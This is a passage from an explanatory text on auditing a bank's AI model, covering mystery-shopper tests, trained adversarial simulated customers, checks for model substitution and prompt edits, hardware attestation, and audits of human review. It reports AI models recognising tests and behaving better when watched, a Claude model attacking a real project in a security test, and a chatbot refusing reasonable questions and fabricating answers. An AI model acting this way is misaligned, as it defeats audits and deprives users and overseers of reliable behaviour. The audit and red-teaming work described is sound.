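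Appeals can bias the result, because the bank will contest only the failures. Suppose the reviewers find 30 failures in 299 hardship conversations and the bank gets ten of them overturned. The failure rate drops from 10% to 6.7%. If the reviewers also wrongly passed 13 of the other 269 conversations, the true number of failures is 33, or 11%. The third person should therefore reread a random sample of the passed conversations along with the contested ones, without knowing which ones the bank contested.

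An appeal may also show that the rule was unclear. The bank can then issue a ruling, but the auditor has to apply it to every conversation in the sample, including those that passed. The published report should give the violation rate before and after appeals.

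## Mystery-shopper testing

A consumer group can't read the bank's logs, but it can produce its own evidence by talking to the assistant. In a *mystery-shopper test*, the tester poses as an ordinary customer without telling the assistant or the front-line staff. The bank's managers may know about the test and may have paid for it.

The method is much older than chatbots. Since the 1970s, American researchers and fair-housing groups have sent pairs of testers to the same landlords and estate agents. The testers present themselves as equally qualified but differ in race or ethnicity. In 2012 a study for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran more than 8,000 of these tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Agents mentioned 11.4% fewer available units to Black renters than to white renters, and 17.0% fewer homes to Black buyers than to white buyers. A Black tester working alone could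 hardly have noticed the difference, because agents usually offered an appointment and at least one home.

Undercover retail checks are simpler because each involves one tester and one rule. The US Federal Trade Commission has sent unaccompanied teenagers to try to buy video games and tickets to films rated for older customers. The ratings are voluntary, so these checks tested whether sellers followed their industry's own standards, much as an audit of the bank tests whether it follows its written policy.

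### Designing the test

The tester first chooses rules that a customer can observe.

| Rule | What a tester posing as a customer can see |
|---|---|
| R1 | Whether the assistant says that it is an AI |
| R2 | Whether it gives personal investment advice |
| R3 | Whether it states account details before checking identity, but not when it opened the account |
| R4 | Whether it starts a transfer, and whether anyone answers |
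| R5 | Only the decision, and how long it took |

The next step is to write the customer profiles. A profile for R4 might describe a warehouse worker with a car loan who lost their job two weeks ago, wants to skip a payment and is embarrassed to ask. It lists what the customer volunteers, what they reveal only if asked, and when they give up. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such profiles to test 20 models on 806 tasks, including customer service and financial advice. The assistant had no access to the profile, and the simulated customer had no access to the scoring rules. Hiding the scoring rules matters because a simulated customer with access to them may steer the conversation towards what is being tested.

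People can play these customers, but language models are cheaper. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often drop one of the customer's goals or reveal something too early. In its retail tests, six models took turns as the customer while the assistant stayed the same. The assistant completed between 33% and 56% of the tasks, depending on which model played the customer. Keeping the customer's remaining goals on a separate list made the simulated customers follow their instructions more closely. An auditor should still check each conversation for lapses by the customer, as Deng and colleagues did, and discard the flawed ones before looking at the assistant's replies.

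The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure, for example by writing the handling contracts described earlier, because the same answers can pass a test of accuracy but fail one of completeness or sourcing. In 2026 the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on questions about voting and found technically accurate answers that were often incomplete and relied on crowdsourced websites instead of official ones.

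Quality and compliance also need separate criteria. The consultancy Entermind ran 26 pass-or-fail quality tests on 24 Malaysian customer-service chatbots. The Star's *Study highlights shortcomings in M'sian chatbots* reports an average score of 49.5% overall and 38.3% in financial services. Six of the chatbots only greeted customers and passed them to a person, which makes them poor chatbots but would fully comply with R4.

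### Repeating conversations and changing one fact

A model can answer the same message well once and badly the next time, so one conversation per profile isn't enough. If a violation occurs in 2% of test conversations, ten independent conversations have an 18% chance of including at least one. The formula used for log samples gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) = 148.3, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation requires 149 conversations.

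The tester should spread these conversations across many profiles. Suppose the assistant always fails one of 50 profiles and never fails the others. The violation rate across all profiles is 2%, but a tester who picks one profile at random and repeats it 149 times has a 98% chance of finding nothing. Three conversations with each profile, 150 in all, would certainly expose the failure. If the assistant instead failed every profile 2% of the time, the two plans would work about equally well. The tester doesn't know which kind of failure to expect, so spreading the conversations is safer.

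The tester can find out whether a particular fact affects the assistant's behaviour by changing only that fact, as in the housing tests. For R4, two customers could describe the same lost job and missed payment, one in fluent English and the other with a learner's mistakes. Suppose the tester runs 200 such pairs.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The assistant transfers both customers | 150 |
| It transfers only the fluent customer | 34 |
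| It transfers only the learner | 6 |
| It transfers neither | 10 |

The assistant failed 8% of the fluent customers and 22% of the learners. In 160 pairs, both customers had the same outcome, which provides no evidence about which one the assistant treats better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 40 pairs, in which the assistant favoured the fluent customer 34 times and the learner 6 times. If language made no difference, the assistant would be equally likely to favour either customer in each of these pairs, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 such tests.

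One pair proves very little, because the assistant might have treated two identical messages differently. Deng and colleagues reduced this problem in five of their six subject areas by saving the assistant's first reply and having every simulated customer continue from it. A mystery shopper can't return a live chatbot to an earlier point in a conversation, so they can only reduce the problem by repeating the test more times.

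Some changes to a test message also change the correct answer. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tailored its election questions to ten US states and collected 400 answers from each model. Voting rules differ by state, so testers need a separate answer key for each one. At the bank, the assistant should not transfer the customer once the lost job is removed from the message. Trying both versions will also catch an assistant that transfers everyone.

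The tester should keep every conversation, including the uneventful ones, and record the exact messages, the date and time, the website or app, and whether the customer was logged in. Screen recordings are harder to dispute than copied text. The tester should also send a hash of each day's files to an outside party, as the bank should do with its logs.

The date of a test matters because companies change their systems. After the early 2024 test in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Anthropic announced a trial of a pop-up that would direct Claude's US users to a voting-information website. The test's findings could still be accurate for Claude as it was a few weeks before the announcement.

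### Tests of real deployments

A consumer group could run a test at the bank much like Liu and colleagues' test of city chatbots. They extracted 42 clauses from public policies and instructions for the chatbots of Tampa, Denver and Seabrook. They sent 30 questions to each live chatbot and judged 48.9% of the 90 replies wrong. The error rate was 43.3% for Tampa, 50.0% for Denver and 53.3% for Seabrook. The best and worst chatbots differed by only three wrong replies, far too few to rank them.

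The questions were deliberately difficult, so the 48.9% is not the error rate for ordinary residents. In the researchers' sample of real conversations from a company's chatbots, the overall rate was 17.4%. The cities may also have internal instructions that outsiders can't see, so a reply that broke the published policy could have followed an unpublished one. An outside tester can fairly report that a reply broke the published policy, but shouldn't guess whether it followed internal instructions.

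*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested far more deployments. OpenAI lets users build their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, and publish them in a store if they follow its usage policies. The researchers searched the store for chatbots related to three rules against academic dishonesty, fostering romantic companionship and compromising other people's privacy. A program then sent each chatbot five direct questions through the ordinary ChatGPT website, and a model judged the answers.

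Of the 782 custom GPTs tested, 58.7% broke the relevant rule at least once. The share was 98.0% for romantic chatbots, about two thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. One violation was enough to fail, so a chatbot that broke a rule in 10% of its answers would fail a five-question test 41% of the time. Rodriguez and colleagues chose this standard because they wanted to know whether a chatbot could produce prohibited content, not how often it did. The search terms also affected the result, since a chatbot that appears in a search for "girlfriend" may well have been built to do what the rule forbids.

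The researchers also prepared disguised requests, but people's agreement on whether the replies broke a rule was close to chance (0.13, compared with 0.83 for direct requests). They therefore used only direct requests in the main test. The model judge matched a person's labels on 97.5% of direct requests, in a check of only 40 replies.

They also tested the underlying models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and concluded that most violations came from the models' own behaviour, which customisation tended to amplify. Comparing an assistant with its underlying model helps to decide who should fix the problem. A mystery shopper at the bank usually couldn't do this, because customers don't know which model the assistant runs on.

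In a pilot by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, the testing firm Verify AI examined a multinational insurer's public chatbot, which gives driving advice based on a 200-page document. The testers saw only the chatbot's answers and did not know which model or filters it used. They used 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 driving questions that the document might not cover, and 50,000 attempts to make the chatbot misbehave. The work took the testers about 38 hours and the insurer about eight. Fees for commercial models came to less than £1,000.

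The insurer knew about the test, and the testers worked in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system, so this wasn't strictly a mystery-shopper test. The arrangement made it practical to ask 160,000 questions. The chatbot stops answering after ten consecutive questions, so that many would require at least 16,000 conversations, which the operator of a live website would probably notice.

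Many of the apparent errors turned out to be refusals to answer reasonable safety questions. The chatbot also often made things up. The testers could find faults from its outputs alone, but they struggled to confirm the fabrications and were slow to diagnose faults because they couldn't see which passages the chatbot had retrieved.

### The dispute over the October 2026 election test

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had the consultancy Dewey Square Group test seven chatbots on questions from real voters. McQue (2026) reported the October results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. About 14% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists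 Before Midterms* (2026), 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, which lets outside software send messages to a model, and that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web interface.

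Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because voters use a deployment and not the bare model. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a ChatGPT feature that provides registration deadlines and voting locations from the nonprofit Democracy Works. Someone testing an OpenAI model through the developer interface could miss this feature and underestimate what ChatGPT users get.

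But the objection doesn't explain the errors if the website produced about as many. The nonprofit's reply is therefore the right kind of answer, and it would be stronger with published results from both the website and the developer interface for the same questions, asked on the same days. Testers who need thousands of answers could use the developer interface for most of them and repeat a few hundred randomly chosen questions on the website. If the results differ, the website results show what voters see.

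### Training a model to act as the customer

Fixed scripts find only the failures their writers anticipated. In *PROBE*, Mishra and colleagues trained a small language model to look for other failures by posing as a customer of their simulated airline. The airline's booking assistant runs on a model more than seven times as large and must follow 20 rules.

The small model sees only the conversation, as a real customer would. During training, a scoring system with access to the full trace rewards it for exposing violations. The first violation of a rule in a conversation earns full credit, the second violation of the same rule earns half, and later ones earn nothing, which encourages the model to look for new problems. The scoring system also rewards the model for getting further into the booking process and for writing like a plausible customer.

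Mishra and colleagues then compared several kinds of simulated customer in 50 new conversations each. Programs, not a model judge, checked which rules the assistant had broken.

| Simulated customer | Share of the 20 rules exposed at least once |
|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | 5% |
| Larger model without training | 35% |
| Larger model with a few examples | 45% |
| Small trained model | 55% |
| Fixed scripts based on an expert's answer key | 55% |
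| Cooperative simulated customer | 60% |

The trained model exposed 11 rules and the ordinary scripts exposed one. But scripts did just as well when an expert had first worked out what would trigger each rule. The bank has only five rules, so its auditor could write good scripts without training a model. Training a model is more useful when a policy is long or nobody knows where it is weak.

The cooperative customer exposed violations of one more rule than the trained model did because it completed bookings, and that rule applied only at booking. The trained model rarely got that far, and more than 90% of the assistant's tool calls were flight searches. A mystery shopper who acts like an ordinary customer and completes the transaction can therefore find violations that a more sophisticated tester misses.

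The percentages measure the share of rules the assistant broke at least once, not how often it broke them. A version of the small model that earned credit for any violation, including repeats, would have ranked as the best tester by total violations, but it got the assistant to break only 35% of the rules.

The training carried over only partly to other assistants. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the airline assistant's model with one from another family, the trained customer still exposed 40% of the rules, while the scripts exposed 5%. On *τ-bench*, a separate customer-service test, training raised the number of rules exposed from two to three out of ten. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might do better or worse.

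A consumer group would have trouble using the method on the bank because the training needs the hidden trace. The group could train a customer on an imitation of the bank's assistant and then send that customer to the real one, but the group would still see only violations that appear in the conversation. Mishra and colleagues intend the method for companies testing their own assistants, and warn that the trained customers could also help someone exploit the gaps.

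### What a tester can't measure or see

Testers choose the mix of customers they invent, so the share of test conversations that go wrong may not match the bank's violation rate. In the earlier example, the assistant failed 1% of the 1,600 customers who described their hardship plainly and 75% of the 400 who only hinted at it, or 15.8% overall. A tester who split test conversations evenly between plain and indirect messages would expect a failure rate of 38%, more than twice the true figure, even with the right rate for each group.

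Testers can publish a separate violation rate for each kind of customer, so that anyone who knows how common each kind is, such as the bank or its regulator, can calculate a weighted total. Even without that total, a single confirmed violation disproves full compliance. Finding no violations is weaker evidence, because the test covers only the kinds of customer the tester thought of, and some systems behave differently when they detect a test.

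R3 is harder to test because accessing an account before the identity check leaves no sign in the conversation. In the European Union, a tester with a genuine account may be able to ask the bank for a record of when it was accessed. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, that customers can find out when and why a bank consulted their data. If the bank's answer showed that the assistant had accessed the account too early, it would prove a violation. However, that case concerned access by employees, and a bank might argue that access by software is different.

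For R5, timing sometimes helps show whether a loan officer reviewed a refusal. An officer is unlikely to have reviewed one that arrives at three in the morning, four seconds after the application. A refusal that takes two days isn't evidence of review, since the file may have sat unopened.

Testing R4 can also harm real customers. If 149 invented customers ask for a transfer, they may take up the time of staff who should be helping people in financial trouble. Most test conversations can end as soon as the transfer starts. In a few conversations, spread over different days and hours, the tester should stay in the queue to find out whether anyone answers.

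### Legal risk and protection for testers

A company's terms of service may forbid false identities, automated messages or testing altogether. If it catches a tester, the company can sue for breach of contract or close the account, which can end the project even if no case goes to court. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site.

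Testers in the United States face less risk of criminal prosecution than they used to. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. A federal court concluded that breaking a website's terms of service was not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In 2022 the Department of Justice said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites should not by itself lead to charges. Companies can still sue, and other countries have their own laws.

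Knowingly making a false statement to influence a bank's decision on a loan can be a federal crime in the United States, so testers of lenders generally make enquiries but don't submit applications. As a result, private mystery shoppers largely can't test R5. Some regulators, unlike private groups, have the power to test under a cover identity.

In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a Black housing tester could sue a company that had falsely told her it had no vacant apartments, although she never intended to rent one. She could sue because the Fair Housing Act gives people a right to truthful information about available housing regardless of race. Customers have no comparable general right to a chatbot that follows its owner's policy.

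*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing problems. Deployers could make the same promise. The bank could publish limits on the number of test conversations to control the load on its staff, and keep the tests a surprise by providing test accounts that look like ordinary ones and letting testers choose the dates without notice.

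Testers who don't have permission can still reduce the risk. Liu and colleagues' rules for testing live chatbots require testers to respect posted terms and request limits, and to use only services that are open to the public or that the owner has authorised them to test. Testers must not submit real personal information or trigger transactions. These rules protect both sides but prevent some useful tests. For example, a tester who follows them can't test a bank's chatbot if the bank's terms prohibit all testing. This is a good argument for making permission a legal right instead of leaving it to the bank.

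## Whether the system tested is the system customers use

The insurer's chatbot described earlier ran in a staging environment, and some of the disputed election answers came through a developer interface. In both cases, a critic could object that customers use a different system. An auditor needs four premises to conclude from the tested system's compliance that customers' conversations also comply.

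| Premise | How it could fail at the bank |
|---|---|
| Customers reach the same model | A supplier switches to a cheaper model at busy times |
| The model runs in the same configuration | The live system prompt lacks a line that the test copy has |
| The system treats testers like customers | The software or the model recognises the test |
| Nothing has changed since the test | An engineer edits the prompt a week later |

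A mystery shopper on the bank's public website talks to the live system, so they mainly have to check for special treatment and later changes. An auditor who tests a copy has to check all four. Even then, the test conversations have to resemble those of real customers.

### The same model

Large models are expensive to run, so a company that sells access to one can save money by serving a smaller model or a *quantised* copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. If the bank's software supplier buys access through a reseller, the bank could be paying for one model and getting another.

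Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to check this statistically. The auditor sends 25 prompts to the *endpoint*, the address where the seller offers the model, and to a trusted reference copy. Each prompt gets about ten replies from each side, because a model's replies vary. The auditor then compares replies to the same prompt position by position and counts the matches. If two reference replies match in a positions on average, two endpoint replies in b, and one of each in c, the test statistic is

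a + b − 2c.

If both sides run the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. For example, if a = b = 20 and c = 14, the result is 12. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sides many times and recalculates the result each time. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give 12 or more, the endpoint fails. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models failed a test of this kind against the versions Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

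A dishonest seller might notice the repeated prompts and send them to the genuine model. To avoid this, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt once and take the prompts from real users' conversations in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. They score each reply by how predictable its words are under the genuine model, then rank it among 100 replies from that model. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly. The test often detected heavily quantised copies but missed most lightly quantised ones. It also needs a local copy of the genuine model, so it can't be used on models whose developers don't release them.

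A seller may also use a cheaper model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests for this by asking endpoints for random numbers, because models differ in which numbers they tend to produce. Suppose 5% of the genuine model's replies look unusual, compared with 65% of the cheaper model's and 23% of the endpoint's. The cheaper model then handles (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05) = 30% of requests. This is the same formula used earlier to correct for a judge's false flags. For pairs of models that differ enough, the method detected substitution in 30% of requests 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases.

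Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers for model substitution, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. *KBF* (2026), which tests facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, found 7 of 28 endpoints inconsistent with their reference models. Both studies focused on resellers, so their figures are weak evidence about substitution when a bank buys directly from a developer.

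A mismatch can have causes other than fraud. The random-number test flagged 14 of 15 pairs of companies offering the same model, because of quantisation and differences in their software. In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, an endpoint failed Gao and colleagues' test every time because it dropped the space at the start of each reply. With the space restored, it failed about a fifth of the time.

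The bank's audit should compare the system customers use with the system the auditor tested. A quantised model is acceptable if the auditor tested the same quantised model. The auditor should run the comparison on the direct connection between the bank's software and the model, because the bank's prompt and documents would alter the replies. A mystery shopper has no access to that connection.

### The same configuration

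The auditor can make a fingerprint of the configuration by calculating a hash of each part and comparing it with the live system's.

| Part | Tested on 1 October | Live on 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4be1 | 90c7 |
| Tools | 77d0 | 77d0 |
| Filters | c35a | c35a |
| Documents | 1f08 | 1f08 |
| Model version and settings | b962 | b962 |

Here somebody has edited the prompt. The hash doesn't show whether the edit matters, because correcting a comma and deleting R4 both change it. The auditor also needs a version record with the old and new text, the date, the author and the reviewer. Documents that change daily, such as a list of interest rates, need a separate hash, or the combined hash will never match.

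If the bank's own software calculates the hash, it could report the approved prompt's hash while using another prompt. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a loader that compares the model's files and settings with fixed hashes before the model can start. A bank could add its system prompt to the same check.

A single edit can have large effects. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, that replies to users on the social network X. Grok then began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that the change was unauthorised and violated its internal policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the editor had got around xAI's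 review process. xAI had blamed another unauthorised change for an incident that February.

An audit completed on 13 May would have been out of date the next morning. Testing the underlying model wouldn't have caught the problem, which xAI traced to the prompt. Users noticed this edit because the replies were so strange, but they might never notice an edit that made a bank's assistant slightly slower to offer a transfer.

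xAI promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring. It also published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, as The Decoder (2025) reported. Outsiders can now compare the published prompt with xAI's stated policies, but they still have to trust xAI that the live chatbot uses it.

### What secure hardware can prove

Secure hardware can replace some of that trust. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't normally read or alter. The chip can sign an *attestation*, a statement of which software it has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to link a model to its test result:

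1. The sealed machine starts from published software. The chip signs the software's hash along with a new encryption key.
2. The model's owner and the auditor check the signature, and compare the hash with that of the published software.
3. The owner encrypts the model with the key and sends it to the machine. The auditor does the same with the test program and the questions. Neither side sees the other's files.
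4. The machine hashes the files, runs the test, and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes to the result.
5. When customers use the service, a sealed machine loads the model only if its hash matches the audited one. It then signs each reply together with the customer's message, the model's hash and the test result.

A customer can thus confirm that the audited model produced a reply, without seeing the model. For the bank, the hashed files would also have to include the system prompt, filters and tool definitions. Otherwise the bank could run the audited model with a different prompt. Attestation doesn't cover the loan officers or the staff who answer transfers, so it can't establish compliance with R5 or show that anybody helps the customers R4 covers.

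Attestation also can't improve a weak test or filter. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used secure hardware to prove that a safety filter had run before each reply. Their checks caught every simulated attempt at tampering, and the filter and replies took 25% to 38% longer. But one of the filters they used caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the researchers warn against presenting proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

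Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small Llama model at 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second and a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 per second and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. Much of the gap arose because the prototype couldn't use graphics chips, but commercial services now can. In September 2026 the AI company Cohere added secure processors and graphics chips to its hosted service at no extra charge. Cohere says that every reply comes with an attestation report, but Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, found it unclear whether the hardware is verified for each request or only at start-up. OpenAI began testing a similar service with a small group of customers in November, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). Both services are meant to hide customers' data from the seller, so an auditor would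 still have to link the running system to a test result.

Recent break-ins show that the hardware is only part of the protection. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that one breached server at Phala was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another company, NEAR AI, the hardware worked, but the attested software contained a flaw that let an attacker run malicious code. Customers also have to trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the machine, because Intel (2025) does not promise that its secure hardware will prevent certain physical attacks.

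Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for trusted hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes how a company can commit to a model and a hidden prompt, then prove that it used them for a particular reply without revealing either. One proof for a very small model took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. At the default settings, a company could replace just under half of the words in every reply and still pass. Stricter settings require more computation.

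### The same treatment for testers and customers

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official emissions tests with the same engines and software as the cars customers drove. The software used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to recognise the laboratory test, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Comparing software fingerprints would not have exposed the cheating, because the tested cars and customers' cars ran the same software.

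Road tests exposed the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars with portable instruments in ordinary driving. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, although both had met it in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a supposed fix. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation.

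A deployer could cheat in a similar way by giving the auditor's accounts a better model or stricter filters. Unequal treatment can also be unintentional, since companies often try two versions of a prompt on different customers, and the auditor's accounts may all happen to get the same one.

An AI model may also behave differently in a test even if the deployer has not instructed it to, because models sometimes recognise tests. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an investigation of a security test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI replayed the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

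Unannounced tests help against a deployer that would prepare for the auditor, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. Comparing test results with the logs addresses both problems, because the logs record conversations with real customers. Suppose the assistant fails in 3 of 300 test conversations where the customer mentions hardship, and in 30 of 299 real ones that the auditor sampled at random. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but the test customers may have been easier to understand than the real ones.

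To find out, the auditor can run a new test using the opening messages of real hardship conversations, with personal details removed. If the assistant now fails about 10% of the time, the original test was too easy. If it still fails only 1% of the time, the difference more likely comes from the configuration or special treatment. The comparison also depends on a complete log.

### When an audit result expires

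If the bank edits its prompt every two weeks, it runs about 26 versions a year, and an annual test covers one of them. The bank and the auditor should agree in advance on which changes invalidate which test results.

| Change | Results that lapse |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | R1 to R4, and R5 if the new model words or labels refusals differently |
| Edited system prompt | R1, R2 and R4, plus any other rule that the prompt enforces |
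| Changed tools or account permissions | R3 |
| Changed filters | Every rule that the filters enforce |
| New documents on investments or hardship | R2 or R4 |
| Changed staffing or review procedure | R4 or R5 |
| Reworded rule | The result for that rule |

Routine updates, such as a new interest rate, needn't void the audit's findings if the auditor has approved that type of update. But any edit to the prompt should at least trigger a short test, because a sentence added for R2 can change how the assistant handles R4.

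Fixed renewal dates are easy to plan and enforce, but they leave bad changes in place for a long time. Suppose an edit raises the failure rate for hardship customers from 1% to 10%. With 2,000 such customers a month, the assistant fails 180 more every month. If the edit comes at a random point in the year, an annual audit finds it after six months on average, when the assistant has failed about 1,080 additional customers. Quarterly re-testing, which some certificates require, would reduce that to about 270.

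A small test after each change can catch the problem before it reaches customers. If the auditor runs 50 hardship conversations and blocks the edit when three or more fail, the test would stop the bad edit 89% of the time. It would wrongly stop an edit that left the failure rate at 1% only 1.4% of the time. However, the auditor would still need 299 conversations without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1%.

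Re-testing after a change works only if somebody knows about the change. The bank may not know that a reseller has switched models, and xAI's reviewers did not approve the edit to Grok. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reseller may pass one check and not stay consistent afterwards. Some changes also don't alter the fingerprint. In a recession, for example, more customers may describe their hardship in ways the assistant doesn't recognise.

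Auditors can use Gao and colleagues' test to monitor inexpensively for unannounced model changes, because it can compare an endpoint's current replies with its past ones. The auditor saves a set of replies during the audit and sends the same prompts again every week. With a 1% false-alarm rate, 52 weekly tests have about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm, so the auditor should repeat a failed test before questioning the bank.

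The bank needs a short test after each known change and full audits on fixed dates, with some unannounced checks in between. The published result should include the fingerprint of the tested version, and should lapse when the live system's fingerprint changes, unless the agreement exempts the change. The auditor should decide which changes qualify, because the bank saves money every time it calls one minor.

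## Auditing procedures, and the certificates based on such audits

Neither software fingerprints nor conversations with the assistant can show whether the bank follows R5, the rule that a person reviews every refusal the assistant recommends. An applicant gets the same letter whether an officer spent twenty minutes on the file or nobody opened it. If an auditor asks the assistant whether a person will check the decision, it will probably answer yes, but only because R5 is in its instructions.

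The auditor therefore has to examine the procedure itself. In financial auditing, a *control* is a procedure or software setting that enforces a rule. The PCAOB's standards describe four ways to test a control, listed here from weakest evidence to strongest.

| Method | Applied to R5 |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the loan officers what they do |
| Observation | Watch them work through an afternoon's refusals |
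| Inspection | Read the review records |
| Reperformance | Review the same files again and compare the decisions |

Observation is weak partly because officers who know that an auditor is watching will open every file.

### Design and operation

A control is *well designed* if it would enforce the rule whenever it works as intended. It *operated effectively* if it worked as intended throughout the period.

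Suppose the bank's loan software won't send a refusal letter until an officer has entered a decision. The auditor checks the design by reading the procedure, looking at the software's settings and following one refusal from start to finish. This may take only an afternoon, but it can reveal serious flaws, such as a button that approves fifty refusals at once. It might also show that the software misses the applicants described earlier, whom the assistant tells to reapply instead of marking them "refuse".

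Checking the operation takes longer than checking the design. Suppose the assistant recommends 1,000 refusals a month. In June, with two officers on holiday, a manager turns off the lock and sends 400 letters to clear a backlog. An auditor who examines only the design in October would find the lock on and see no problem. The 400 letters are 3.3% of the year's 12,000, so even a random sample of 60 refusals would miss them all 13% of the time. A program that compares every letter with the review records would find them, and a record of who changed the lock's settings would show that the manager had turned it off.

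A single item in an audit checklist often covers both the design of a process and its operation. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of AI customers to examine whether processes exist to track and close audit findings, and to ensure that the organisation carries out and documents the corrections. A bank could use a flowchart to show that it has such processes, but it would need records to show that it made the corrections.

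### Testing whether officers review the refusals

The bank first has to define what counts as a review, because otherwise a glance at the screen might qualify. The definition could require that the officer open the application, compare the assistant's reason with the lending criteria, and have the authority to reverse the decision.

The auditor then traces refusals to named officers. The auditor should start with the letters the bank sent, because a refusal that skipped the review would never appear in the officers' queue. For each letter, the auditor looks for an officer's decision with an earlier timestamp, and checks staff records to confirm that the officer was authorised and at work. If an officer approved 300 refusals while on holiday, somebody may have shared a password, or a program may have filled in the name.

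A name on every case still doesn't show that anyone reviewed it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a computer system to flag claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis. Company doctors could then sign off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An auditor who checked only for a doctor's approval would have found nothing wrong. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system sped up payment for routine screenings.

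The time per case is therefore useful evidence. If a careful review takes ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 refusals a month takes 167 hours, which is more than one full-time officer's work. If the bank assigns one officer to the job for half the week, the auditor knows before opening a log that most reviews must be much shorter. Short times are better evidence than long ones, because an officer can leave a file open during lunch but can't read a ten-page application in 15 seconds. Some fast decisions are legitimate, for example when the applicant is 16 years old.

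*Overrides*, the cases in which an officer reverses the assistant, are harder to interpret. Suppose officers reverse 10 of a month's 1,000 refusals. Either the assistant is almost always right or the officers almost always click "approve". To find out, an experienced officer from another branch rereads a random 300 of the 990 approved refusals and finds that 15 of them, or 5%, contradict the bank's lending criteria. At that rate, about 50 of the 990 were wrong. If the ten reversals were correct, the assistant made about 60 wrong recommendations and the officers caught one in six. Because the sample is small, the share they caught could be anywhere from about one in nine to one in four.

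The auditor can also hide the assistant's recommendation from the officers in a random half of the cases. If the officers refuse 99% of applicants when they see the recommendation and 85% when they don't, the recommendation changes their decision in about one case in seven.

The most direct test is to insert known errors. Airport security agencies do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. At the bank, the auditor could invent 60 applications with plainly wrong refusals, such as one where the assistant read a monthly income of 4,200 as 420. An officer who opens the payslip will notice the error. If the officers catch 24 of the 60, the detection rate is 40%, with an exact 95% interval from 28% to 53%. If they catch all 60, the auditor can report with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of such errors.

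Obvious inserted errors test whether officers open the files at all, while subtler ones, such as a misapplied rule about overtime pay, test how well they review them. The auditor should also look at the officers' decisions on ordinary files, since an officer who reversed every refusal would catch every inserted error.

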